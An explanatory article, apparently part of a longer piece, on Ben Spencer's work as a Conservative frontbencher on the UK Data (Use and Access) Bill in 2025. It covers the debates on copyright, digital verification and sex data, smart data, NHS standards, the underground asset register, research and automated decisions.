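# Ben Spencer's work as Conservative frontbencher on the UK Data (Use and Access) Bill, 2025

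## The bill, its Conservative origins and Spencer's position at second reading

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 is a UK law on how businesses and public bodies share, check and protect data. The Labour Government introduced it as a bill in the House of Lords on 23 October 2024. It received Royal Assent on 19 June 2025, according to the Government's *Data (Use and Access) Bill* factsheets. Ben Spencer, the Conservative MP for Runnymede and Weybridge, led for the official Opposition on much of the bill in the House of Commons between February and June 2025.

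Spencer worked for ten years as an NHS doctor specialising in mental health. He holds a doctorate on decision-making capacity, a person's ability to make a particular decision for themselves. He entered Parliament in 2019, and Kemi Badenoch made him Shadow Minister for Science, Innovation and Technology when she became Conservative leader in November 2024. He held that post throughout the bill's passage and until the reshuffle of 31 August 2026, which The Spectator's *Badenoch bets on a new economy team* (2026) called "a complete reboot" of the front bench. He is now Shadow Minister for AI. ConservativeHome, a website that covers the party, lists him in the team shadowing the Cabinet Office, under the deputy leader, Alex Burghart.

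Peter Kyle was Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology. Chris Bryant, the Minister for Data Protection and Telecoms, handled the bill's details and was also the minister for the creative industries. Spencer worked under Alan Mak, who shadowed Kyle. Times Higher Education's *Badenoch appoints Alan Mak as shadow science secretary* (2024) reported Mak's appointment the day before Spencer took up his post. Victoria Collins spoke for the Liberal Democrats. In the Lords, Viscount Camrose, who had co-sponsored the Conservatives' own data bill, worked on this one from the opposition benches.

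### What the bill would do

The bill covered a great deal of ground. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (2024), in its *Explanatory Notes* to the text as introduced, described these main parts:

- Smart data schemes, under which a business must share a customer's data with an authorised third party if the customer asks. The third party might use it to compare tariffs or switch supplier. The model is open banking, which over 10 million consumers and small businesses were using by July 2024.
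- Digital verification services, which confirm facts such as identity electronically. The bill provided for a framework of rules, a public register of certified providers and a trust mark for them to display. It also let public authorities disclose personal information to registered providers for these checks.
- The national underground asset register, a digital map of buried pipes and cables, which the bill put on a statutory footing. More than 600 organisations own such assets, and diggers hit them by accident about 60,000 times a year, at an estimated cost of £2.4 billion.
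- Electronic registration of births and deaths in England and Wales, in place of paper registers.
- Changes to data protection law. They included a new lawful ground for using personal data ("recognised legitimate interests"), clearer rules on consent for scientific research, and wider scope for organisations to make significant decisions about people by computer alone.
- A new regulator, the Information Commission, with a chair and chief executive, to replace the single office of Information Commissioner.
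- Information standards for health and adult social care in England, which would now bind the companies that supply IT as well as the bodies that provide care.

Shorter provisions dealt with smart meter licensing, biometric records, researchers' access to online safety data and the preservation of a child's online data after a suspected suicide.

Peers had added many further provisions by the time the bill reached the Commons. Baroness Kidron's amendments required AI developers to be open about the works they train on and to comply with UK copyright law. Viscount Colville had added a public interest test for scientific research, Lord Lucas a requirement about records of people's sex, and Baroness Owen an offence of creating sexually explicit deepfakes. Kyle told MPs he would seek to remove the Colville and Lucas amendments.

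### Two Conservative predecessors

Conservative ministers introduced the first version of this legislation in July 2022 and replaced it on 8 March 2023 with the Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill. They said in a statement republished by Parallel Parliament (2023), a website that carries the parliamentary record, that they had worked out the changes with industry, business, privacy and consumer groups. The second bill cleared the Commons and reached committee stage in the Lords. Westminster Brief's *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill* dates the last activity there to 20 March 2024. The bill fell when Rishi Sunak called the general election.

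Kyle said at second reading that Labour had offered to pass the earlier Conservative bill in the "wash-up", but the Conservative Government had refused. The wash-up is the last days of a Parliament, when the parties agree which unfinished bills to hurry through. Sir John Whittingdale, who had taken the bill through its Commons committee and report stages, did not dispute Kyle's account and said he shared his regret.

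The European Audiovisual Observatory, which tracks media law, described Labour's bill as essentially a revision of the Conservative bill that fell. By its account, Labour dropped the Conservatives' loosening of the duties on record-keeping and data protection impact assessments. Labour also dropped an exemption for "vexatious" requests by people asking to see their own data, and a plan to replace data protection officers with "senior responsible individuals". Whittingdale thought the differences minor and technical, but he regretted losing the "vexatious" test because answering such requests takes up firms' time. Bryant replied that the test would have made it harder for people to get their information.

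### The Commons stages and what an opposition can do in them

Westminster Brief's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* dates the bill's first reading in the Commons to 6 February 2025 and its second reading to 12 February. At second reading, MPs debate the principle of a bill and do not amend its clauses. A public bill committee, a small group of MPs, then examines the text clause by clause. The whole House can amend the committee's version at report stage, and third reading is a final debate on the result. Because this bill began in the Lords, any Commons changes then had to return there, and the two Houses would exchange messages until they agreed. The timetable MPs approved on 12 February gave the committee until 18 March and allowed one day for both report and third reading.

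Spencer's side could not win a vote in the Commons unless many Labour MPs changed sides. The Institute for Government, a think tank, has put the Conservative parliamentary party at 120 MPs, plus one suspended. During the second reading debate, the chair announced that an unrelated vote on online safety regulations had gone 320 to 178. A shadow minister can still table amendments and new clauses, force votes that put each party's position on record, and make ministers explain themselves. He can also seek support in the Lords, where the Government has no majority. Mak reminded the House that ministers had already lost several votes on the bill in the Lords.

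Parallel Parliament's *All 5 Ben Spencer contributions to the Data (Use and Access) Act* (2025) includes an exchange from the committee's first sitting, on 4 March. Spencer supported the Government's technical amendments but asked why a bill in its third iteration still needed them, and who had pointed out the need. Bryant answered that one of them corrected the grammar and that this was "just a question of filleting". He did not say who had pointed out the need, and the committee agreed the amendments.

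### The speech of 12 February 2025

Spencer gave the Opposition's closing speech at 5.40pm, more than three hours into the debate. According to the transcript on Parallel Parliament, he introduced himself as a "self-professed data geek" and described the Conservatives as the "original architects" of the bill. He welcomed what he called its Conservative-led policies: quick proof of identity, better-joined public services (his example was information shared across the NHS) and economic growth from smart data. He called much of the bill "technical and uncontroversial".

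The Conservative claim to authorship was largely fair. Kyle had already conceded that a lot of the bill was based on its predecessor, and Whittingdale found very little in it to disagree with. The front benches disagreed about the NHS measure, which Bryant said in reply was a Labour addition. Earlier that afternoon he had made a similar claim about "meaningful human involvement" in automated decisions, and had to apologise to Collins because the Conservative bill had contained that too. Spencer did not ask for the return of the lighter duties on business that Labour had dropped, which were the clearest policy difference between the two bills.

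Spencer's main criticism concerned the accuracy of data. He argued that if people are to prove their identity electronically, the services checking it need to be able to rely on the data public authorities hold. He pointed out that the Government's minister in the Lords had said there must be "a single version of the truth" but had opposed an amendment meant to guarantee it. "Biased data is worse than no data, and wrong data is worst of all," Spencer said. He singled out the recording of biological sex as particularly important.

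He also welcomed the Government's response on security for the underground asset register, where Camrose had pressed for guidance to users. Spencer expected the committee to return to what "public interest" means in scientific research.

Spencer did not mention automated decision-making in his speech, though other speakers had discussed it at some length. Rebecca Long Bailey, a Labour MP, asked Kyle what clause 80, which relaxed the restrictions on such decisions, might mean for journalists' sources. Collins wanted a right to an explanation, a right of appeal and meaningful human intervention. Iqbal Mohamed, an independent, gave the fullest criticism, saying the clause would turn a general prohibition with exceptions into a general permission and leave it to the person affected to complain. Spencer said he "particularly liked" Mohamed's speech because it looked at the whole bill, including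 civil liberties and data protection, but did not say whether he agreed with it.

Spencer's tone was more conciliatory than that of Mak, who had opened for the Conservatives by calling Labour's approach to AI and copyright "a total failure" and listing eight "acts of harm" against science and technology. Spencer said the Opposition was ready to work with ministers "wherever possible", and argued that visible co-operation would reassure technology companies and investors. The bill received its second reading without a vote.

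### Declining to choose between opt-in and opt-out

Copyright dominated the debate, although neither Labour nor the Conservatives had put it in the bill. Companies train generative AI models on large collections of text, music and images, much of it under copyright. An opt-in system requires developers to get the rights holder's permission before using a work, while an opt-out system lets them use it unless the rights holder has reserved it. In December 2024 the Government had opened a consultation on four options, of which it preferred an opt-out. Hansard's *Commons Chamber* (2025) records a minister confirming on the morning of the debate that the consultation would close on 25 February.

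The Conservatives had been under pressure on this all afternoon. Pete Wishart of the Scottish National Party asked Mak whether he now opposed the opt-out, which Conservative MPs had seemed to favour in a debate a few weeks earlier. Kyle then asked him twice more. Mak said that the creative industries thought the proposal unfit for purpose and that he was "not in government". He later said that his party would respond once the consultation had closed. Max Wilkinson, a Liberal Democrat, backed an opt-in in his speech and said that the Conservatives had criticised his party's stance, but "at least we have an opinion". He also offered to give way if the shadow minister wished to clarify the Conservative position, but nobody took up the offer.

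An hour later, Collins asked Spencer to clarify where the Conservatives stood. Spencer replied that their position was "pretty much exactly" what he had just set out: there were challenges with the opt-out and with the alternatives, any British rule had to take account of what other jurisdictions might do, and the Government should answer its consultation as soon as possible. Wilkinson asked whether he would go further and support the opt-in that the creative industries wanted. Spencer declined, saying it would not be appropriate to make "a unilateral declaration from the Dispatch Box" during a live consultation on such a complicated area.

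This point had some merit. Nobody in the chamber could say how an opt-out would work in practice, and Bryant himself accepted that creators did not yet have a simple technical way to reserve their rights. He agreed with Whittingdale that the Government should not go ahead without one, and he had just set up two working groups, one of them on transparency.

But an open consultation is a weak reason for an opposition party to stay silent. It obliges the Government to keep an open mind, because ministers have to weigh the replies and decide. Other parties are free to say what they think, and the Liberal Democrats had done so, as had Whittingdale from the Conservative back benches. He told the House that he had "profound reservations" about the opt-out and would prefer an opt-in or a licensing system. He also said that the last Conservative Government had considered a copyright exception for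 text and data mining and rejected it because of the damage it would do to the creative industries. Spencer chose not to rely on that decision, although he could have done so without committing his party to anything new.

The consultation had only 13 days left, so his reason for waiting would soon lapse. Mak had already promised Conservative amendments at later stages, but those he described would press ministers to respond to the consultation more quickly, without settling the choice between opt-in and opt-out.

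## Digital verification and the dispute over sex data

Spencer supported the bill's plans for digital verification services. He disagreed with ministers about the public records these services would consult, especially records of people's sex. Between March and May 2025, Parliament rejected each remedy he backed.

### How a digital check works

Nobody has to use a digital verification service. For people who choose to, the bill set up this sequence:

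1. A company obtains certification and joins the public register.
2. Someone who needs to prove a fact, such as their age, asks a registered company to confirm it.
3. The company checks the fact against a record that a public authority holds. Clause 45 allows the authority to disclose the information and to charge a fee, but does not oblige it to disclose anything.
4. The company passes the confirmation to the business or public body that needs it.

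Bryant called clause 45 a "permissive information gateway", according to Parallel Parliament's transcript of the committee. An authority that uses it does not breach a duty of confidence, but data protection law still applies. Clause 49 requires the Secretary of State to publish a code of practice on what authorities should share, with whom and how securely. Both Houses must approve the first version. Spencer asked whether the code would cover proportionate disclosure, which means handing over no more than the check requires, and Bryant said it would.

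Spencer illustrated the idea with a nightclub. At present a customer may have to show a driving licence at the door, and the club may scan it and keep a copy. The club then holds the customer's name, address and date of birth, although it only needed to know that they were old enough. With a digital verification service, the customer would ask a registered company to confirm that they are over 18. The company would check an official record and send the club a yes or a no, so the club would have no other data to store or lose. McConvey (2026), in *‘Policy intention is becoming much clearer’ on digital ID*, reported new official guidance on a closely related case, the use of certified digital IDs to buy alcohol.

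Some people cannot or do not want to use such a service. Steff Aquarone, a Liberal Democrat, proposed in committee that organisations be required to offer a non-digital check where practicable. Spencer supported "the sentiment" but was unsure how a binding duty would work for small providers as opposed to public services. Bryant opposed the proposal because it would put new obligations on businesses in what was meant to be a voluntary system. He said the Equality Act already protected some groups and that the Office for Digital Identities and Attributes, which oversees the services, would monitor how inclusive they were.

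Aquarone tried again at report stage on 7 May with new clause 7. He argued that people shut out of a service would have to go to court to establish their rights, and cited a 2021 study in which more than half of those offline earned less than £20,000 a year. Bryant replied that the duty could be hard on businesses that exist only online, such as some banks. But the clause applied only where a non-digital check was "reasonably practicable", which seems to meet that objection. Spencer did not discuss the clause in his speeches that day, and it did not go to a vote.

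### The committee removes the Lords' provisions

Peers had added provisions to the bill on the accuracy of data used in digital verification. Spencer said these required public bodies to be certain that sensitive data was accurate, particularly before sharing it. Government amendments 10 and 11 removed the provisions, and Spencer opposed both amendments on 4 March.

Spencer argued that a verification company normally relies on the authority's database rather than the original paper record, so an error in the database would reach everyone who relied on the check. As in February, he singled out sex data, which doctors use to run cervical and prostate screening and to interpret test results, and which helps to protect single-sex spaces.

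Ministers had argued that the Lords' provisions could breach the right to private life. Spencer replied that digital checks protect privacy because they let people disclose so little. He said a landlord letting a room in single-sex accommodation might have good reason to ask a tenant's sex, but an ordinary landlord probably would not. He argued that anyone who did not need the information should not collect it, that people should be able to refuse to give it, and that the existing provisions allowed for this. Bryant interrupted to say that they did not.

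Spencer was right that a well-designed check limits what a business learns. The nightclub would learn nothing about a customer's sex, however the authority had recorded it. This helps less when a business asks for more than it needs, because a tenant who refuses to answer may lose the flat.

The committee agreed the Government's amendments. When it reached clause 45, Spencer asked what would happen if a check drew on a local authority record that someone had later changed, so that it showed gender rather than sex. Bryant, who had suggested that common sense would settle questions of access to single-sex spaces, had no answer ready and promised to write to Spencer before the next sitting.

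### The Sullivan review and the Supreme Court

Before the bill returned to the whole House, the Government published a review by Professor Alice Sullivan of how public bodies record sex and gender, which strengthened Spencer's case. He told MPs that Sullivan had found bodies confusing gender identity with biological sex, and that the consequences included patients missing from health screening, unreliable research and inaccurate police records. He complained that ministers had held the report since September 2024 and that the science department had still made no formal statement about it.

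In April 2025, the Supreme Court ruled that "sex" in the Equality Act 2010 means biological sex, even for someone with a gender recognition certificate, which gives legal recognition to a person's acquired gender. Spencer put the number of certificate holders in the UK at 8,500.

Spencer also concluded from the ruling that public bodies must collect data on biological sex to meet their duties under the Equality Act. Bryant accepted the ruling but did not think it went as far as Spencer's proposals. The ruling settled the meaning of "sex" in that Act but did not decide what every public database should contain.

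### New clause 21

Spencer's own proposal was new clause 21, which he moved at report stage. The text, as reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), gave the Secretary of State three months from the bill's passage to make regulations for public authorities. The scheme had these main parts:

- "Sex" would mean sex at birth, male or female, wherever an authority collected sex data. The authority could also record an acquired gender, but only as it appeared on a gender recognition certificate and where the law allowed.
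- Authorities would have 12 months from the start of the regulations to review the sex data they held. They would have 18 months to take reasonable steps to correct or erase inaccurate entries, and to report to the Secretary of State.
- The Secretary of State would keep a register of authorities approved to supply sex data for digital checks, and would add an authority only once satisfied that its data was accurate.
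- Until an authority was on the register, verification companies could take sex data only from the birth records of the General Register Office.

The last two parts would have caused practical trouble, because the register had to open within a month but authorities had up to 18 months to produce the reports they needed to join it. Birth records might therefore have been the only source for a long time. Someone born abroad normally has no entry in them, so could not have had their sex confirmed digitally. No MP raised this in the debate, though Bryant said a linked amendment appeared to rule out using clause 45 for anything involving sex.

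The House rejected new clause 21 by 363 votes to 97. The 97 included 91 Conservatives and three members of Reform UK. The Liberal Democrats, the Scottish National Party, Plaid Cymru and the Greens voted with Labour against it.

Bryant agreed with Spencer that accuracy mattered, but gave five reasons for opposing the new clause:

- The Government was already working on data standards, and departments were considering how to respond to Sullivan. Ministers wanted to deal with sex and gender data as a whole, taking in the effects of the Supreme Court's ruling.
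- The bill did not change what evidence a person could use to prove their sex or gender. It let people do digitally what they could already do on paper, and different rules for the two would "sow further division".
- People were very unlikely to use digital checks to enter a single-sex ward or other female-only space. He expected them to prove things like age, address, qualifications and the right to work.
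- The proposals went "significantly further" than the Supreme Court's findings.
- They could interfere with the right to private life by requiring authorities to record biological sex whether or not this was justified in the circumstances. They also took no account of the control that the Gender Recognition Act gives certificate holders over information about their gender history.

He also pointed out that the previous Government's bill had no such clause, although this part of it was otherwise nearly identical. The Conservatives could fairly answer that both the review and the ruling came after their bill had fallen. But Spencer had told the House that Sullivan's report showed the last Government's concerns to be "entirely justified". If Conservative ministers already had those concerns, it is hard to see why their bill did not address them.

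### Was it about accuracy?

Spencer told MPs that the new clause was "about data accuracy, not ideology", and his medical examples support him. A patient whose record shows the wrong sex may never be invited for screening, and he pointed out that trans people need the right screening as much as anyone. Some Labour MPs shared the underlying concern. Tonia Antoniazzi said she hoped to work with the Government on applying both the review and the judgment across departments. Allison Gardner wanted accurate records of both biological sex and gender identity, but grew more uneasy the more she read of new clause 21. She wondered what other characteristics people might have to prove next, and whether she would need a baptism certificate to prove her religion.

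Accuracy also depends on what a record is for. Spencer relied on the accuracy principle in the UK GDPR, which Bryant summarised on 14 May as requiring data to be accurate and not misleading "for the purpose for which it is ...". A hospital planning cervical screening needs to know who was born female, but an office that records sex only to address letters to "Mr" or "Ms" does not. New clause 21 set one meaning of "sex" for both. That is a choice about what public records should describe, and people can disagree about it even when they agree on all the facts.

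The new clause also covered only sex data. Bryant expected people to use digital checks mainly for other things, and the nightclub example depends on dates of birth. Spencer proposed no review of those records and no deadline for correcting them. The accuracy problem he raised was real, but it does not explain why he limited the clause to sex data.

### Self-identification "by the back door"

Spencer's other main argument was that doing nothing would bring in self-identification, under which official bodies accept a person's own statement of their gender without a certificate. He reasoned that many public records mix up sex and gender. Verification companies would draw on those records, and single-sex services might rely on the companies' checks. Someone whose record showed their gender rather than their sex could therefore obtain what looked like official proof of sex.

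A week later, in the debate on 14 May, Bryant conceded that some public authorities keep sex and gender data in the same field, but said that existing law dealt with the problem, according to Westminster Brief's transcript. If an organisation asked for a person's sex at birth, he said, the authority must not supply data that recorded gender more widely, and the verification company must not rely on it. He added that the Government would "respond appropriately" if it found an authority sending mislabelled data.

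This states the law correctly, but an authority can comply only if it knows what its own records show, and it may not know when one field holds both kinds of information. Spencer had identified a real weakness, and the Government's answer relied on someone noticing the error afterwards.

His conclusion was still too strong. The bill gave nobody a new way to change a record, and it did not change who may enter a single-sex space. A mistaken entry could mislead a service whether it arrived on paper or digitally. The danger was that digital checks would spread existing errors and make them look more reliable. How much this matters depends on whether single-sex services will use the checks. Spencer said they could and Bryant thought it very unlikely, but neither offered evidence.

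### The fear of outing trans people

Several MPs feared that new clause 21 would out trans people. Christine Jardine, a Liberal Democrat, warned that information people had kept private could become public. Her colleague Vikki Slade said that driving licences and passports would show sex at birth, so trans people would reveal their history whenever they travelled, changed jobs or bought an age-restricted product. Siân Berry of the Green Party spoke of a "mass outing" and objected that authorities would have to undo past changes to people's gender markers. James Naish, a Labour MP, said he could potentially understand the NHS recording sex at birth but saw no reason for the driving licence agency to do so.

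Spencer replied that opponents had widely misrepresented the new clause. "There would be no outing of trans people," he said, because the clause included the principle of collecting as little data as possible. On 14 May he added that it had not covered how identity documents should show the sex of someone with a gender recognition certificate.

The text of the new clause supports him on some of this. It did not require any authority to start collecting sex data or mention passports or driving licences, and a digital check of age would not have revealed anyone's sex. Slade's account of shopping and travel therefore went beyond what the clause provided for.

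Berry was right about past changes, however. Authorities would have had to review existing entries and correct or erase those that did not show sex at birth. If a trans woman with a gender recognition certificate was recorded only as "female", an authority that kept collecting sex data would have had to record her as male under new clause 21, with "female" as her acquired gender where the law allowed. Any official who could see both entries would know that she was trans. If a digital check included sex, the birth record might not match her passport. Spencer's safeguards limited how many people would see this information, but they did not justify a promise that nobody would be outed.

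Nadia Whittome, a Labour MP, asked Bryant to confirm that the Government would not bring in something similar by another route. He said the Government did not intend to.

### The Lords amendments

The Conservatives tried once more in the Lords. Spencer explained on 14 May that new clause 21 was out of scope there, so Viscount Camrose had proposed revised versions of the provisions peers had passed earlier. Peers voted for the revised versions two days before the Commons debate.

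Lords amendments 32B and 32C would have required the Secretary of State to examine whether the authorities supplying digital checks recorded sex reliably, meaning biological sex and, where lawful and relevant, sex as it appears on a gender recognition certificate. Amendments 52B and 52C would have let the Secretary of State put the same definitions into a data dictionary, a common list of what terms in public records mean. Spencer supported all four. He again warned of self-identification "through the back door" and said the whole system would fail if people could not trust it.

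These proposals were milder than new clause 21. They set no 18-month deadline for correcting every authority's records, and ministers could choose whether to create the dictionary. Amendments 32B and 32C also directly addressed the weakness Bryant had conceded that afternoon, by requiring someone to check the sources before errors spread. Bryant objected mainly to the timing. He wanted to finish the work on data standards and see updated guidance from the equality regulator before legislating, and he remained concerned about privacy.

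MPs rejected amendments 32B and 32C without a counted vote, calling off the division and agreeing the Government's motion, according to Westminster Brief's transcript. The Deputy Speaker had ruled that amendments 52B and 52C engaged financial privilege, the Commons' claim to control public spending. By convention, the Lords does not insist on an amendment that the Commons has rejected on that ground. When the bill returned to the Commons in June, Spencer spoke only about AI and copyright.

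### The position since the Act

The Act has no special rule for sex data in digital checks. Section 45 lets public authorities disclose information within the limits of data protection law, so the data must still be accurate for the purpose of each check.

Spencer told MPs that the equality regulator's guidance would come before Parliament in June 2025, but it took much longer. In August 2026, Sugg (2026) reported on the final Code of Practice in *The Equality and Human Rights Commission's final draft summary*. Campaigners were challenging the Code by then. The Code may help a service decide whom it can admit, but it does not correct the records that a verification company consults.

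The verification system is only now coming into use. In September, McConvey (2026) named the first companies to carry the trust mark in *UK Trust Mark awarded to first five DVS providers*. The next day, Burt (2026) reported in *UK invites digital ID providers to join testing for machine-readable DVS register* that the Government was also asking companies to help test a machine-readable version of the register.

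Official guidance has meanwhile made the system more dependent on the Government's own records. Burt (2026) reports in *UK guidance indicates only gov't digital ID wallet will get primary credentials* that certified companies will receive only "derived" credentials, which are made from an original that stays in the Government's digital wallet. If the original is wrong, the copy will probably be wrong too. Spencer raised this concern in committee, and it applies to a date of birth as much as to a person's sex.

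## Data sharing, research and automated decisions

Spencer supported most of the bill's measures for sharing data between organisations. He disagreed with ministers about what security to require of the organisations receiving the data and about what counts as research.

### Smart data

The bill's first 26 clauses gave ministers the power to create smart data schemes by regulations, sector by sector, after consulting the businesses and consumer groups concerned. The regulations can cover "customer data", such as the amount of electricity a household uses, and "business data", such as a supplier's tariffs. A comparison service needs both kinds of data to find the household a cheaper deal.

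According to Parallel Parliament, Spencer said at the committee's first sitting on 4 March that these clauses would help to "open up a digital revolution" by extending the success of open banking to other sectors. He noted that the bill did not use the term "smart data".

He also questioned Bryant about Government amendments 7 to 9. These let the Treasury empower the Financial Conduct Authority, the financial services regulator, to make rules for companies that act for a customer as well as for those that only read the customer's data. Spencer asked whether the department had consulted the regulator. Bryant did not know, but after officials passed him papers he said it had, and that the regulator was content. Spencer also corrected his earlier statement that he supported the Government's technical amendments, saying he had meant only that the Conservatives would not oppose them.

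Collins's new clause 15 would have required a road map within 12 months for extending smart data across the economy. She pointed to Australia, which already had such rights in finance, energy and telecoms. Bryant said the Department for Business and Trade would publish a strategy later that year, so the difference between them might be "just semantic". A strategy does not bind ministers as a statutory deadline would, and customers gain nothing from these powers until a minister uses them.

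### A former doctor's case for common NHS standards

Spencer had argued for sharing NHS data many times before the bill, and did so again at second reading. He declared an interest as a former doctor married to a doctor. "We focus on AI, but we need to get the basics right," he told MPs. He expected that transferring records faster between hospitals, surgeries and other settings would help clinicians make better decisions and improve patients' outcomes.

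A GP surgery and a hospital may keep records in systems that cannot easily exchange them. The bill requires the companies that supply those systems to meet common information standards. Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, a minister in the Lords, said that this would save 140,000 hours of NHS staff time a year and let authorised staff see a patient's data in an emergency, according to Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2024).

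She also explained that the standards govern how organisations process information they may already share lawfully, and do not change the rules on whether to share it. A hospital that withholds a record because it is unsure whether it can legally disclose it will still be unsure when its software is compatible with the surgery's.

Spencer also said that NHS systems had to be good enough to meet the standards, and he asked the Government to continue and speed up the upgrades that Conservative ministers had planned. He qualified his claim about the benefits with the words "if implemented effectively".

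### Security for the underground asset register

Spencer also supported the national underground asset register, the digital map of pipes and cables. Baroness Jones put its value at more than £400 million a year, from quicker data sharing, fewer accidents and shorter delays. The map could help builders avoid gas mains, but it could also help someone who wanted to damage them.

Viscount Camrose had persuaded peers to add a safeguard requiring the Secretary of State to give guidance on the cyber-security measures organisations should have in place before receiving information from the register. The Government moved to delete this provision in committee on the afternoon of 4 March. Three weeks earlier, Spencer had welcomed the Government's response on the register's security, but he opposed the deletion.

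He distinguished the security of the register from the security of the organisations using it. The Government had concentrated on the register. Baroness Jones had told peers that the register released data only for approved purposes, that officials could audit all access, and that the National Cyber Security Centre had helped to develop its controls. Those controls limit who can obtain a plan of the cables under a street, but they do less to protect a copy on a contractor's poorly secured laptop, which was the problem Camrose's guidance was meant to address.

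Beyond the Vote's *Speeches by Spencer*, an index of his contributions in Parliament, shows that he first looked for a compromise. He said Bryant understood why people wanted the provision, and he asked whether the Government would propose its own version. He told Bryant they were "speaking in parallel lines". He did not accept that the Lords' wording was ambiguous, and said the Conservatives would oppose the Government's amendment unless it offered a new text or promised one.

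The committee agreed to the Government's amendment. Ministers had a comfortable majority on the committee and had won that morning's two votes on digital verification by 13 to 4 and 12 to 4. Spencer kept to the subject afterwards, asking twice whether a planned consultation would cover cyber-security. He also asked whether Bryant had just disclosed a vulnerability to the committee.

Ten weeks later the Government produced the kind of replacement he had asked for. On 12 May Lord Vallance, the science minister, proposed a new duty to give guidance, which the Government had drafted with help from the security services. It differed from Camrose's version in three ways:

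- It covered security in general. The guidance could deal with matters such as vetting staff, and the Government would not have to publish details of the register's own cyber-defences.
- It said who the guidance was for, namely the people and organisations with access to the register.
- It applied to Northern Ireland as well as England and Wales.

Camrose said he was "delighted" and supported the new text. Two days later the Government asked MPs to accept it, and Bryant said the register felt "a long time coming", according to Westminster Brief. Spencer did not mention the settlement in his speech that day.

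Most of the credit belongs to Camrose, who devised the original safeguard and whom Vallance named when explaining why the Government had acted. Spencer kept the issue open when the Commons removed the safeguard, and he was right that ministers could write a version they accepted. Of the changes he sought in committee on 4 March, this one came closest to success.

### When is research in the public interest?

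The committee reached data protection on 11 March. Spencer welcomed "sensible and long-overdue clarifications" to the UK GDPR but was less sure about the new definition of scientific research.

The definition of scientific research matters because data protection law normally stops an organisation from collecting personal data for one purpose and then using it for an incompatible one. The law gives research more freedom, subject to safeguards. A company that sells a fitness app might collect heart rates to show customers how hard they have exercised, and later want to study them for signs of disease. If the study counts as scientific research, the company can reuse the data more easily.

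The bill extended this treatment to any research that "can reasonably be described as scientific", including commercial and privately funded work. Viscount Colville, a crossbench peer, feared this was too generous, and the Lords agreed to his condition that the research also be in the public interest. At second reading, the Conservative MP Sir Jeremy Wright asked what "scientific research" meant, and Spencer highlighted the question when closing the debate.

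In committee, Bryant defended the removal of Colville's condition. Spencer replied that he had "a great deal of sympathy" with what peers were trying to achieve in parts of their amendment, because the provision concerned the secondary use of people's data, but he said the public interest was difficult to define. As a "scientific purist", he could argue that even blue-sky research, which has no immediate practical aim, was in the public interest if everyone benefited from the knowledge once it was shared.

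Vallance later told peers that the test would "chill basic and curiosity-driven research", but on Spencer's reading most such research would pass. The test might still be worth the paperwork, because his proviso about sharing would exclude some research. The fitness company could claim a public benefit if it published what it learned about heart disease, but its claim would be much weaker if it kept the results to itself and used them to sell subscriptions.

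The law firm RPC's *Status update on the UK's new Data (Use and Access) Bill* reports that the Information Commissioner's Office said in February 2025 that it could provide guidance on what "the public interest" meant in scientific research. Guidance would have reduced the uncertainty about the definition, but researchers would still have had to show that they met the test.

Spencer also challenged Bryant's claim that the clause narrowed the law. He said that this "certainly was not my understanding", because the UK GDPR currently allowed only statistical, archiving and "genealogical-type" purposes. His summary left out scientific research, the most important category, which the existing law already lists alongside archiving, historical research and statistics. But he had good reason to question the claim, because the existing law also encourages a broad reading of "scientific research" that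 includes privately funded work, and the bill put that breadth into a formal definition.

Vallance put the Government's case more carefully on 12 May. He said that anything that did not already count as scientific research would not count under the bill, and that the word "reasonably" made the requirement tighter. That supports a claim that the clause did not widen the law, and perhaps that it narrowed it a little. The effect of "reasonably" will depend on the regulator and the courts.

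Peers then discussed the "Frascati" definition of research, which comes from an international manual for measuring research and development. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, called it universal and well accepted and urged support for Colville. Lord Winston, a Labour peer and fertility scientist, disagreed. He said in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate* (2025) that devising new applications of existing knowledge was the work of technologists, and he thought Colville's earlier amendment had been "really inappropriate".

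The Act has no general public interest test for scientific research. It requires one only for studies in public health.

### What clause 80 changed

Clause 80 made it easier for organisations to let computers take important decisions about people. It replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR. Open Rights Group (2024), a digital rights campaign, called Article 22 a "highly effective" protection against harmful decisions and discrimination.

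Article 22 gave people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it had legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation could fully automate such a decision only if it was necessary for a contract with the person, the law authorised it, or the person had explicitly consented.

The enacted text, *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, Section 80* (2025), puts four new articles in its place:

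- **Article 22A** defines the terms. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using software to assess a person's characteristics or behaviour.
- **Article 22B** keeps a stricter rule for special category data, such as data on health, ethnicity or religion. An organisation cannot use such data in a solely automated significant decision unless the person has explicitly consented, or the decision is necessary for a contract or has a basis in law and there is also a substantial public interest. The article also bars these decisions where the organisation relies on the bill's new ground of "recognised legitimate interests".
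- **Article 22C** sets the safeguards. The organisation must give people information about the decision, let them make representations, provide human intervention if they want it and allow them to contest the result.
- **Article 22D** gives the Secretary of State power to make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement, which decisions have a similarly significant effect, and the safeguards.

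The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026.

Baroness Jones told peers that the old law left organisations unsure when they could automate a decision, and that some resorted to "token human involvement" to escape the rules. An employee who approves every recommendation without examining it is one example. Article 22A covers this case because the employee's involvement is not meaningful.

### A refused loan under the old and new law

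Suppose a woman applies online for a loan. The bank's software refuses her within seconds based on her income, debts and repayment history, and no employee looks at the application. The refusal is likely to count as a significant decision under either law.

Under the old Article 22, the bank would have needed one of the three exceptions. It would probably have argued that automation was necessary to enter into the contract, but she could have disputed that if staff could reasonably have assessed the application. Otherwise the bank could have asked for her explicit consent or had an employee take the decision. If it relied on the contract or her consent, it would also have had to let her obtain human intervention, give her view and contest the refusal.

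The main change under the new law is that the bank no longer needs an exception to leave the decision to software. It still needs an ordinary lawful ground for using her data, and the decision must be fair. It must also tell her about the decision and give her the Article 22C safeguards, which let her ask for an employee to review the refusal, much as she could before.

But if the software also uses her medical records, the bank will normally need her explicit consent, because health data is special category data and so falls under Article 22B.

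### Support for the change and objections to it

techUK's *Briefing on Automated Decision Making in the Data (Use and Access) Bill* (2024) supported the reform. techUK, a trade association for technology companies, called it a "risk-based approach" that distinguished low-risk from high-risk uses, and gave checks on eligibility for credit as a low-risk example. That is reasonable for a check that only tells someone which loans they might get. A bank can run it instantly, and a mistake may cost the customer little.

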